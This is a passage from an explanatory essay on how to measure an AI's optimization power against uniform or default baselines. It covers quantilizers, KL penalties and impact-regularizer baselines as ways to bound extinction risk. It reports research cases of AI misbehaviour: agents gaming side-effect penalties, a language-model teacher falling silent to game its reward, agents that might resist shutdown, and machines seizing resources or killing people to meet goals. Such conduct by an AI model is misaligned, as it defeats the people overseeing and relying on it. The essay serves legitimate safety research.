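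The case for phase-space volume as the right measure is stronger than the case for pH over concentration. As a system evolves, a set of its microstates may stretch and fold into a complicated shape, but by Liouville's theorem its volume stays the same. Under a measure without this property, the same set of histories could count as common at noon and rare at one o'clock. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) lists this property among the requirements for a suitable measure, along with being uniform and not contrived. It adds that the measure only has to capture what "most" states are like. Many measures agree about that, and it is meaningless to say that a set takes up exactly a third of the space.

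Some physicists also deny that the measure expresses ignorance. *Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) argues that giving equal weight to all the states in a narrow range of energies is not just a way of guessing without knowledge. It appeals instead to the fact that most of these states look like thermal equilibrium.

It is less clear how widely this applies. Gryb (2025), in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, agrees that the standard measure has served physicists extremely well for almost two centuries, but says that counting possibilities usually involves some convention. He argues that the standard measure fails for the universe as a whole. No measurement would reveal it if everything doubled in size overnight, so he removes overall size from the description. The volume of a set of states is then no longer guaranteed to stay constant over time.

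Liouville's theorem also causes a problem for premise 2, that a strong optimizer brings the world into a small set of states. If "the world" means an isolated system and "states" means microstates, no machine can do this, because the volume of the set of possible microstates never shrinks. A freezer narrows the range of possible microstates for the water inside it only by widening the range for the air in the kitchen. The premise can still hold for part of the world, or for a coarse description of it, but whoever uses the premise has to say which part or description they mean, because the standard measure doesn't determine this.

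### Forecasting from the present

We can't tell from a region's size when a system will enter it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) points out that Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements would identify the same equilibrium state even if nothing in the system ever moved. One school explains the approach to equilibrium by *typicality*: almost all microstates are equilibrium microstates, so a system that starts elsewhere will almost inevitably end up in one. Critics, including the philosophers Roman Frigg and Jos Uffink, reply that we can't conclude a system must leave a small region for a large one without also assuming something about how it moves. Others think this assumption is unnecessary. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) makes the related point that measure theory gives the sizes of sets but doesn't determine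 whether a particular world is typical.

To make a forecast, physicists combine the measure with the laws of motion. They give equal weight to every microstate compatible with the system's current macrostate, and none to the rest. Then they let those microstates evolve. The forecast probability of an event is the fraction of those microstates, by volume, that lead to it.

Suppose a partition holds a gas of 10²² molecules in the left half of a box 20 centimetres long, the right half is empty, and someone removes the partition. At that moment all the molecules are on the left, but a uniform count over the whole box gives this a probability of 1 in 2 to the power 10²², which is effectively zero. As *Absorbing the Arrow of Electromagnetic Radiation* (2022) describes, we should instead spread the probability evenly over the microstates that fit the macrostate known at that moment. It is then overwhelmingly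 likely that the gas will fill the box, but not immediately. Air molecules at room temperature move at roughly 500 metres per second, so after a microsecond most have gone about half a millimetre and nearly all the gas is still on the left. The uniform count over the whole box therefore predicts the state of the gas very well after a minute, but very badly after a microsecond.

The same procedure applies to the Earth. The present macrostate includes more than eight billion people, a breathable atmosphere, crops in the fields and the Sun overhead. Some compatible microstates lead to all the air rushing out of every room at once, but they take up a negligible part of the volume. In nearly all the rest, people will still be here in an hour. Nobody can carry out the calculation, but its result isn't in doubt. According to *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020), a full version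 of this framework gives a probability for any statement one can make about phase space, and "there will be humans in an hour" is such a statement, at least in principle.

Physicists also spread probability evenly over states, but normally only over the states that fit what we know. Used this way, the measure that supposedly shows humans to be improbable gives them a probability near 1.

Someone still has to decide what goes into the macrostate, and *Absorbing the Arrow of Electromagnetic Radiation* refers only to "appropriate" variables without specifying them. If we described the Earth by nothing but its mass, chemical composition and average temperature, nearly all the compatible microstates would lack humans, and we would conclude that there are probably no humans now. But we can see that there are humans, so we can correct that description. No comparable observation tells us whether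 to prefer side lengths or volumes in the cube factory. The exact weighting also matters less here than in the cube factory. The same paper notes that many other probability distributions would work as well as the uniform one for thermodynamic predictions.

### Why the past needs its own assumption

The procedure gives badly wrong answers when physicists use it to infer the past. For example, nearly all the microstates that fit a glass of water with a half-melted ice cube in it lead to less ice in an hour, which is correct. But the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so nearly all of those microstates also had less ice an hour ago. This reasoning implies that the ice cube formed by itself out of lukewarm water and is now melting again.

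Philosophers of physics call this a disastrous retrodiction (a prediction about the past). It is worse for the Earth than for the glass, because it would make the present population, fossils and history books a chance fluctuation out of something more disordered. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) observes that it would very probably make all our memories and records wrong. Those records include the results of the experiments that led people to accept statistical physics.

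The philosopher David Albert's remedy is the *Past Hypothesis*, the assumption that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that equal weight then goes only to microstates that fit the present macrostate and could also have developed from that early one. This rules out the ice cube's strange past, because no such history starts from the early macrostate. Forecasts stay the same, provided that the microstates with abnormal futures are scattered throughout the region and not clustered among those with normal pasts.

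The early macrostate occupied a tiny fraction of the volume of phase space. The physicist Roger Penrose estimated in 1989 that a universe picked at random would start in such a state about once in 10 to the power 10¹²³ tries. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) calls the resulting distribution over phase space "extremely biased". Anyone who based their expectations on equal weight for all possible states would have to conclude that our universe almost certainly did not begin in that state. Physicists who accept the Past Hypothesis conclude that the weight should not be spread over all possible states.

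The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers regard the Past Hypothesis as a law of nature and others as a plain fact about how things started, and that the second group disagrees about whether it needs explaining. John Earman thinks it isn't clear enough to be false, because general relativity gives no well-defined sense in which the early universe had a low Boltzmann entropy. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) discusses Wayne Myrvold's view that no such hypothesis is needed. He thinks that because we remember the past but not the future, we never had reason to infer the past from the present macrostate alone. Both Myrvold and Albert use knowledge of the past to reject what counting states alone would imply.

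### From an hour to eternity

The physicists' procedure gives a different answer for each length of time. Let *d*(*t*) be the chance that humans exist after a time *t*, calculated by spreading the weight over the microstates that fit what we know now and running them forward. For an hour, *d*(*t*) is very close to 1. For a thousand years, it depends on wars, diseases, inventions and much else that nobody can calculate. Astronomers expect the slowly brightening Sun to make the Earth too hot to live on in about a billion years, so by then *d*(*t*) is low unless people have moved or found a way to protect the planet. Far later, when the stars have burned out and the remaining matter has cooled, no usable energy would be left for anyone to live on.

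In an idealized case, this sequence ends at exactly the uniform count. Physicists call a system *ergodic* if, from nearly every starting state, the share of time it spends in any region over the long run equals that region's share of the space. In an isolated, ergodic world with limited room and fixed energy, the minute but nonzero fraction *h* of the space that the survival region takes up would therefore also be the share of all time in which people exist. Henri Poincaré proved that a system confined in this way will, from almost every starting state, return arbitrarily close to that state infinitely often. So people would reappear now and then, after waits far longer than the present age of the universe.

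The default distribution and the uniform measure are therefore more like two ends of one scale than rival theories. Someone who expects humans to be here tomorrow and someone who says that almost no states contain them can both be using the same measure and the same laws of motion, with the second looking much further ahead in time.

The far end of the scale is much less secure than the near end. Many systems aren't ergodic, including solids, whose molecules stay near fixed positions, and even the textbook ideal gas. The universe may never settle down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cosmological models in which entropy has no upper limit, so there is no equilibrium to approach. The total volume of states in these models is also unlimited, so "the fraction of all states that contain humans" may have no meaning until someone adds a rule for dealing with infinite volumes.

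People worry about AI because of what it might do long before the stars go out. To use the very distant future as a baseline for this century, a defender of uniform counting has to claim that a powerful machine would soon make the starting point irrelevant. Even then, the uniform distribution wouldn't follow. It arises over time because matter and energy pass through every state they can reach, whereas a machine would steer them toward particular states.

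Two equally powerful machines could be built, one to cover the land with data centres and the other to keep the air and water as they are. The state space is the same for both, and so is the fraction of it in which humans survive. A physicist following the usual procedure would include each machine's circuits and memory in the present macrostate, run the world forward, and get very different chances of human survival for the two.

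## The case for weighting outcomes by what would otherwise happen

A machine that covers the land with data centres takes the world far from where it was heading, while one that keeps the air and water as they are barely changes its course. Critics of the uniform count think a measure of optimization should reflect that difference, so they weight each outcome by how likely it would have been without the machine.

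A uniform count can credit an optimizer with things that would have happened anyway, as with the machine that keeps the Moon in orbit. One forum commenter concluded from a similar example that any such measure needs a *counterfactual prior*, a distribution over what would have happened with something else in the optimizer's place, and that measures that seem to lack one use it implicitly.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* puts such a distribution into Yudkowsky's formula, replacing the share of states at least as good as the outcome with the default probability of doing at least as well. Two bits then mean that the world had a one in four chance of doing this well anyway. From here on, *p* stands for the default distribution. For an action with uncertain results, one averages over them. The definition also explains a commenter's observation that getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley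 and a lot in a desert, even if the person wants it equally in both. The same commenter complained that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem", and people do disagree about how to define it.

A sequel to that essay tried to replace the ranking of outcomes with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. It listed six formal properties that a measure of optimization should have. For example, the measure should be zero when expected utility is the same as under *p*, and doubling all the utilities shouldn't change it, since their scale is arbitrary. The sequel proved that any measure with all six properties is expected utility, shifted and rescaled so that the default scores zero. It also described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of the properties and measures optimization by the smallest disturbance to *p* that would have produced an equally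 good result. All of these measures start from *p*, though none was designed to settle whether powerful machines are dangerous.

### An independent target inherits its baseline

We can split *p* into 1,000 equally likely continuations of the present and suppose that 990 of them contain humans. If we then choose 10 at random as a machine's target, without regard to who survives, each continuation has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, so the target includes on average 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 continuations with humans. That is 99 percent of the target, the same share as in *p*. If the target is a single continuation, the chance that it contains humans is still 99 percent.

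The machine's strength cancels out here for the same reason it did in the uniform count. If 10 of 1,000,000 states contain humans, then on average 0.001 percent of the states in a random target contain humans, whatever the target's size. So anyone who assumes that the target is independent of which states contain humans will get back the survival rate they started with. Neither the uniform count's 0.001 percent nor the default distribution's 99 percent is evidence about what optimization does to people.

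The result is an average over possible targets, so a particular target can have a larger share of continuations without humans. In the example, about 90 percent of random targets of 10 continuations have humans in all of them, and most of the other targets have one continuation without humans. The chance that all 10 lack humans is about 4 in 10²⁴. The calculation also assumes that the machine is equally likely to bring about any continuation in its target, or at least that it chooses among them without regard to human survival.

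Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their model, a system's score is the sum of the true value of what it does and an independent error. Suppose the error is *heavy-tailed*, so that extreme errors are much more common than they would be on a bell curve, and the true value has a much lighter tail. If someone selects only results that score above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold, the average true value of the selected results falls back to what it was without selection, because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, which are unrelated to true value.

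This is a catastrophe for someone who hoped to improve the true value, hence the title. But suppose the true value is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. The same reasoning implies that extreme selection leaves the chance of survival the same as it was under *p*. In both cases the system has optimized something unrelated to what people care about.

### A limit that doesn't need independence

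Few people on either side think a real machine's goal would be exactly independent of human survival. There is also a guarantee that holds for any goal, provided the system doesn't depart too far from *p*.

Suppose a system makes no outcome more than 2ᵇ times likelier than it was under *p*. Let *e* be the default probability of some catastrophe. The catastrophe is a set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of theirs. If no term in the sum has grown by more than a factor of 2ᵇ, neither has the total:

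probability of catastrophe ≤ 2ᵇ × *e*

For example, a catastrophe might have a default probability of one in a million. Ten bits can multiply that probability by at most 1,024, to about 0.1 percent. With 20 bits, the factor is 1,048,576, which puts the limit above 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. For the limit to stay the same, each further 10 bits requires a catastrophe about a thousand times rarer by default.

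This derivation is also elementary, but here the system's strength matters, whereas in the arithmetic of independent targets the number of bits cancelled. A stronger system still does no harm on average if its target is independent of survival, but it could do more harm if the target turned out to be bad.

A high rank doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose a system always reaches an outcome in the best 1 percent by its own ranking. In Yudkowsky's terms, that may be as little as log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. But if the system reaches the same outcome every time, and *p* gives that outcome a one-in-a-million chance, the system has made it a million times likelier, which is about 20 bits in the sense the guarantee depends on. To keep the guarantee, a system has to spread its choices over the best 1 percent in the same proportions as *p* does.

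### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a design that does this. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

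A human trader might run a fund for a month in any of 1,000 equally likely ways, one of which makes the most money but crashes the stock market. The trader would choose that one once in 1,000 tries, while a system that maximizes profit would choose it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable ways, so it would choose it once in 100 tries. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 10, so it would choose it once in 10.

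*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer never picks an action with more than 1/*q* times its base probability. In the notation above, *b* is log₂(1/*q*). The same limit applies to outcomes, because an outcome's probability is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the actions that could lead to it. The default here is what would happen if the machine drew its actions from the base distribution, not what would happen without the machine.

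According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The announcement also explains that telling a system to settle for any action above some threshold isn't enough, because the system could clear the threshold by building a second machine that maximizes without restraint. A quantilizer is unlikely to do that if it would be a highly unusual action under the base distribution.

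*Another view of quantilizers* gives another argument for the design. Suppose a utility function overrates actions by at most one point on average when people choose them in the usual way (the base distribution). It could still overrate an action that people choose once in a million times by a million points. A maximizer may well pick that action because it looks for the highest score. If we know only the average error under the base distribution, some quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result.

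According to Carey, this guarantee fails unless there is a ceiling on how far an action's true value can exceed its score. Without that ceiling, a few actions with large hidden benefits could make the average look acceptable while others did terrible hidden damage, and a quantilizer might pick the damaging ones. The limit on catastrophes avoids this problem because probabilities can't be negative, so nothing can offset a chance of catastrophe.

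Carey also tried approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. On all three tasks the quantilizers did better than the maximizers by the true measure. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The programs had only a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations to learn from, so these results are better evidence about the practical difficulties than about the theorem.

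MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that increases in probability multiply across decisions. A system that uses only one bit on each decision may double the probability of each choice. After 20 decisions, it may have made a particular sequence of choices about a million times more likely, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe is no longer guaranteed to stay unlikely. Keeping that guarantee requires a limit on the system's whole course of action.

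### Limits on the average, and learned defaults

Companies that train language models have often used a looser kind of limit. They reward the model for good answers and penalize it for drifting from a *base policy*, usually an earlier version of the model that only predicts text. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new model to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the outputs the new model produces.

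Because KL divergence is an average, limiting it still allows a few outputs to become vastly likelier if the rest hardly change. If a catastrophe has a default probability of one in a million, a limit of one bit on every outcome allows a probability of two in a million. A limit of one bit on the average allows about 7 percent, and a limit of ten bits on the average allows about 55 percent. Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result for scores. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

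In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a problem that affects both kinds of limit. The base policy is only a learned imitation of people whose behaviour we trust. Even if those people would never take some action, a careful learner in an unfamiliar situation can't rule it out, so it gives the action some probability. A system that maximizes a score can exploit this. They prove that in an unprecedented situation, some nearly optimal policy stays close to an ideal learned imitation, however safe the people were. The two are closest when a short computer program can describe the situation and the score.

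To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They allowed it a total divergence of about 29 bits from its base model. The teacher learned to say almost nothing. The student then said nothing either, and empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little. Another language model judged the original teacher better 89 percent of the time. With a limit of about 14.4 bits, the trained teacher still often fell silent. That limit corresponds to a factor of roughly 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like the student's.

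In the limit above, *e* has to be the probability of catastrophe under the distribution the system actually uses. If people would cause some disaster with a probability of one in a trillion, but its probability under the imitation is one in a million, the guarantee holds only up to 20 bits instead of 40.

One remedy is to learn a default that tends to underestimate the probability of each action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do. They prove an upper limit on the chance of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had stayed in charge throughout. In a toy version, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations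 for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 490 times, and no client left the agency. Nobody yet has a practical way to run the general version.

### Goals that depend on whether humans survive

Defenders of the original argument reply that a powerful machine's target wouldn't be independent of human survival. People use land, energy and materials that the machine could use, and they might try to switch it off. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier argument that any behaviour that makes a high long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the machine, including threats from humans.

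Ten of the 1,000 continuations lack humans. If those ten are each ten times as likely to be in the target as a continuation with humans, the risk of extinction rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If they are 99 times as likely, the risk rises to 50 percent. In the worst case, the target consists of exactly those ten, and extinction is certain.

A weak system can't do this much damage, however much its goal conflicts with human survival. If it makes no continuation more than twice as likely, the risk of extinction can't exceed 2 percent. To make extinction certain, it has to make the ten continuations 100 times as likely, which takes 6.6 bits. Conflict over resources therefore matters more as the system gets stronger, as defenders of the argument would expect.

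The direction of the dependence is less obvious than the reply assumes. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. In most of the continuations that *p* includes, paperclips come from factories that people run. The events most likely to kill everyone without the machine's involvement, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, would also stop the factories. So among the continuations that *p* includes, selecting for paperclips also selects for living humans.

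The relationship reverses only at levels of production that *p* barely includes, where machines run the factories and people are in the way. *Another view of quantilizers* makes a similar point, also using paperclips. A factory that produces more is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number of paperclips is probably bad for the owner. So the reply about resources is strongest when applied to a system that can produce outcomes outside the ordinary range.

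### Outcomes that the default barely includes

People want powerful AI because it could do things that wouldn't otherwise happen. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a system that imitates a good person and concludes that it is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Stricter filtering makes the system more capable but weakens the safety guarantee.

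Suppose the default probability that someone cures a certain disease this year is one in a billion. A system that reliably produces the cure has to make that set of outcomes about a billion times likelier, so at least some of them must gain about 30 bits. If the default probability of human extinction this year is one in a million, a limit on how much any outcome can gain guarantees against extinction only if it is below about 20 bits. A limit loose enough to allow the cure therefore can't rule out extinction, since being worse doesn't put an outcome further from the default.

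Losing the guarantee doesn't make extinction likely. If the system could draw at random from the continuations in which the disease is cured, it would mostly get worlds where human researchers had extraordinary luck and nearly everyone was alive. A quantilizer with a small enough *q* would do this if its base distribution were accurate even for events that rare. But the simplest way to build one is to generate about 1/*q* candidate actions and keep the best, which here means a billion candidates for a single decision. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that this method could compete with training a larger model. A commenter in the discussion replied that quantilizers suit tasks that don't require much filtering.

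A system that plans its own route to the cure loses this protection, because it may choose a method that almost never appears in the lucky worlds. Survival in those worlds is then weak evidence about survival under the system's plan. This is a serious objection to using *p* as a forecast for a very powerful machine. It doesn't justify a return to the uniform count, though, because neither a planned route to a cure nor a lucky one is a random arrangement of atoms.

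A related dispute concerns machines that only imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six opposing arguments. A critic replied that we have no data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining the power to dominate everyone else. The default distribution would therefore have no record to draw on for an imitator with that power. The critic also thought imitation was probably safe, but because it seemed unlikely to give a machine such power.

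Even in familiar situations, *e* depends on what takes the machine's place in *p*. If one company's system is absent because nobody has built anything like it, extinction this year may be very improbable. If it is absent because a rival has released a similar system first, the default probability of extinction could be much higher, and the same number of bits would give a much weaker guarantee.

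## Which default trajectory to compare with

What would happen without a machine depends on whether "without" means that it never existed, that it sits idle from the start, or that it stops today. AI researchers had to define this precisely in the late 2010s, when they began designing agents to finish a task while changing little else, because their code had to compute a default at every step. The podcast AXRP (2021) connected this research with the fear of human extinction. If an AI might endanger people by taking drastic steps toward its goal, such as seizing the power supply, one remedy is to discourage large effects that the goal doesn't require.

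### Three baselines in code

Most of these designs subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − *β* × deviation from the baseline

The number *β* sets how much the penalty matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a robot with a vase in its path and a robot making an omelette. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but doesn't stop the omelette-making robot from breaking eggs.

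Let *s*₀ be the state in which the agent starts and *s*ₜ the state after *t* steps. Let *N*(*s*) be the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is *s*₀, the world as it was when the agent started.
- The *inaction baseline* is *N*ᵗ(*s*₀), which means applying *N* to the starting state *t* times. It is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
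- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is *N*(*s*ₜ₋₁), the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then stopped.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and leaks one litre an hour, and an agent adds five litres an hour. After ten hours the tank holds 140 litres, which is 40 litres above the starting-state baseline of 100, 50 above the inaction baseline of 90, and 5 above the stepwise baseline of 135.

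Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring deviation by *relative reachability*, which is how much harder it has become, on average, for the agent to reach other states:

deviation = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(now, *x*), 0)

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get to *x* and 0 if it can't. If the agent could reach 80 of 100 states from the baseline but can now reach only 60 of those 80, the deviation is 0.2. A discounted version counts states as less reachable the more steps they take to reach.

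### Sushi and a vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on simple agents in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Agents that combined the starting-state baseline with relative reachability scored 0, on a scale where 0 means taking the dish and 1 is ideal behaviour. Nobody can restore eaten sushi, so these agents took the dish to avoid the penalty. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1, because the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too.

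In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back. They put it back because the vase is broken in the comparison world, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Agents with the starting-state or stepwise baseline left the vase safe. So did some agents with the inaction baseline, because their penalty covered only irreversible losses, and taking the vase off is reversible.

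Only the stepwise baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour whichever way the researchers measured deviation. The measure matters too. In a third test, an agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. A cruder measure, which considered only how hard it was to get back to the baseline state, failed this test with all three baselines.

Applied to the whole world, the starting-state baseline would count every meal, birth and new house as damage. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, set it aside because it would lead to stagnation. The baseline works better where the agent makes most of the changes. For example, *Planarian* (2026) describes software that restores an AI agent's working environment to a saved state after the agent deletes the wrong files, though the whole world cannot be restored this way.

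The problem with the vase is more alarming at this scale. Suppose a plague would kill everyone in 2040 if no AI intervened, and a machine is rewarded for stopping it. In the default world, nobody is alive in 2041. Billions of living people are therefore a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the machine has the same reason to kill them as the agent had to put the vase back.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, suggested fixing this by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose more than it gained by undoing the task. The machine in the example would then receive rewards for as long as people stayed alive. However, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps receiving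 rewards after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being shut down.

The stepwise baseline has a different weakness, which is that it includes the delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so its breaking is part of the default. Researchers deal with this by simulating what would follow each action if the agent did nothing afterwards, and penalizing the agent for later damage when it acts. But after that penalty, the agent has no reason to prevent the damage. In Vika's example, a car accelerates toward a distant crossing where a pedestrian will be. The penalty for the predicted collision applies when the car speeds up. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking might even incur a new penalty. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* gives the example of a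 system that has built a working nuclear power plant but not yet its safety features. If the system stops now, the plant will leak radiation, so the stepwise baseline includes the leak. Similarly, if a machine had already begun a change that would make the air unbreathable in ten years, human extinction would be part of its stepwise default.

### Comparing many possible futures

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Nobody has such a model of the world, and even with one, no single default state would be a fair comparison in a chaotic environment.

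Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a test environment with this difficulty. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Some levels also contain "spawners" that create living cells at random, so two runs of such a level differ even without an agent. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore used a distribution of inaction states as the baseline. They ran the level without the agent up to the time of the comparison and then collected the next 1,000 states. They did the same after a run with the agent, and measured how much the average density of each type of cell differed between the two sets. By this measure, two runs without an agent still differed by about 10 percent of the average number of randomly varying cells, though the difference shrinks with more states.

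Successive states can stand in for alternative outcomes because these levels soon settle into steady or repeating patterns. The Earth doesn't settle this way, so 1,000 successive days of history wouldn't show the different ways one day could have gone. A default distribution for the world therefore has to come from a model.

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) had already defined the default as a probability distribution over worlds in which nobody successfully turns the AI on. The reason for the AI's absence also matters, because the worlds where a certain machine never ran may include many in which a war destroyed its data centre first. Armstrong and Levinstein have a signal turn the AI on, and they use the worlds where something interrupts that signal as the default.

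A distribution still needs a suitable description of the world. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* imagines a system that has to cool a data centre. Ordinary cooling and causing an ice age would both eventually change the position of nearly every molecule in the atmosphere. The two are equally far from the default if we count molecules, but they differ in average temperature. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, which produces a different child. A century after almost any action, most people alive may be different individuals from those in the default world, yet the probability that somebody is alive could be exactly the same. Chaos is therefore a good reason to compare the probability of extinction with its probability in the default world, and we can still use the default as a baseline.

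### When doing nothing is dangerous

An idle cleaning robot is harmless, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline has this problem at every moment. The inaction baseline has it too if the agent took over a car that was already moving. If the default is always a crash, almost anything the car does looks good by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road such an agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that it might even decide that letting go of the wheel was the least disruptive choice. An expert could instead write a safe default policy, such as following the road, but Lindner and colleagues say this takes time and isn't always feasible.

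If machines came to run the power grid, hospitals and food deliveries, stopping them all at once could kill millions of people. If the default trajectory is the one where they all stop, a machine that let half as many people die would seem to have done well.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, show how a default baseline can hide a harm that the agent didn't cause. One of their grid worlds adapts a Chinese story in which Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the grid world, a vat with a person trapped inside is on the agent's shortest path. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to save time, and so freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. A penalty for side effects cut the rate to 0.3 percent, because smashing a vat is irreversible and the person stays trapped if the agent does nothing. When the researchers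 also rewarded the agent for improving the other person's situation, the rate rose to 99.8 percent. Replying to a reader in 2020, Krakovna had made the general point that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen.

The choice of default still matters for language-model agents, as it did in the earlier gridworld experiments. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes by these agents when testing them, not when training them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a penalty while the agents are operating, for departing from a fallback action such as deferring or doing nothing. Deferring is safer than doing nothing if a competent person is ready to take over.

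### A default that already includes AI

Nuclear war, engineered diseases or asteroids could end humanity even if nobody builds advanced AI. If their combined chance of doing so were 0.1 percent a year, humans would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years.

A single company can't bring about the world without AI, because its rivals will probably continue if it holds back. The default for its own system therefore includes theirs. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on the easiest path to transformative AI, predicts an eventual AI takeover if developers keep training ever more powerful agents on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for bad behaviour and try to train it away. It doesn't call this inevitable, since people might become worried enough to change their methods. A takeover also might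 not kill everyone. But anyone who accepts even part of this forecast can't assume that nearly every future in the default distribution contains humans.

Suppose humanity faces a 50 percent chance of extinction this century from rival systems. A new machine whose target is independent of human survival leaves that chance at 50 percent. The limit of 2ᵇ times the default risk still holds, but it is no longer reassuring, because it allows certain extinction after a single bit.

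The same thing happens to a recent definition of catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, place an agent's results on a scale between two benchmarks, as they did in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The upper one is still what people could expect without the agent, but the lower one is now the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a series of states drawn uniformly at random. The scale therefore uses both of the baselines in dispute, with the default at the top and, in that example, the uniform count at the bottom. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree *η*, a number from 0 to 1, if

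*V* ≤ *η* × (unrelated value) + (1 − *η*) × (default value)

Suppose only human survival has value, and the unrelated value is close to zero. If humans have a 99 percent chance of surviving by default, a system is catastrophic to degree 0.5 when it leaves them a chance of 49.5 percent or less. If rival systems have already lowered the default to 30 percent, the threshold falls to 15 percent, and a system that leaves humans a 20 percent chance is not catastrophic to that degree. Marklund and colleagues note that their definition is meaningful only if the default is better than the unrelated value. They expect this in realistic cases, though a sufficiently dangerous race to build AI could be an exception.

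### Blame, decisions and forecasts

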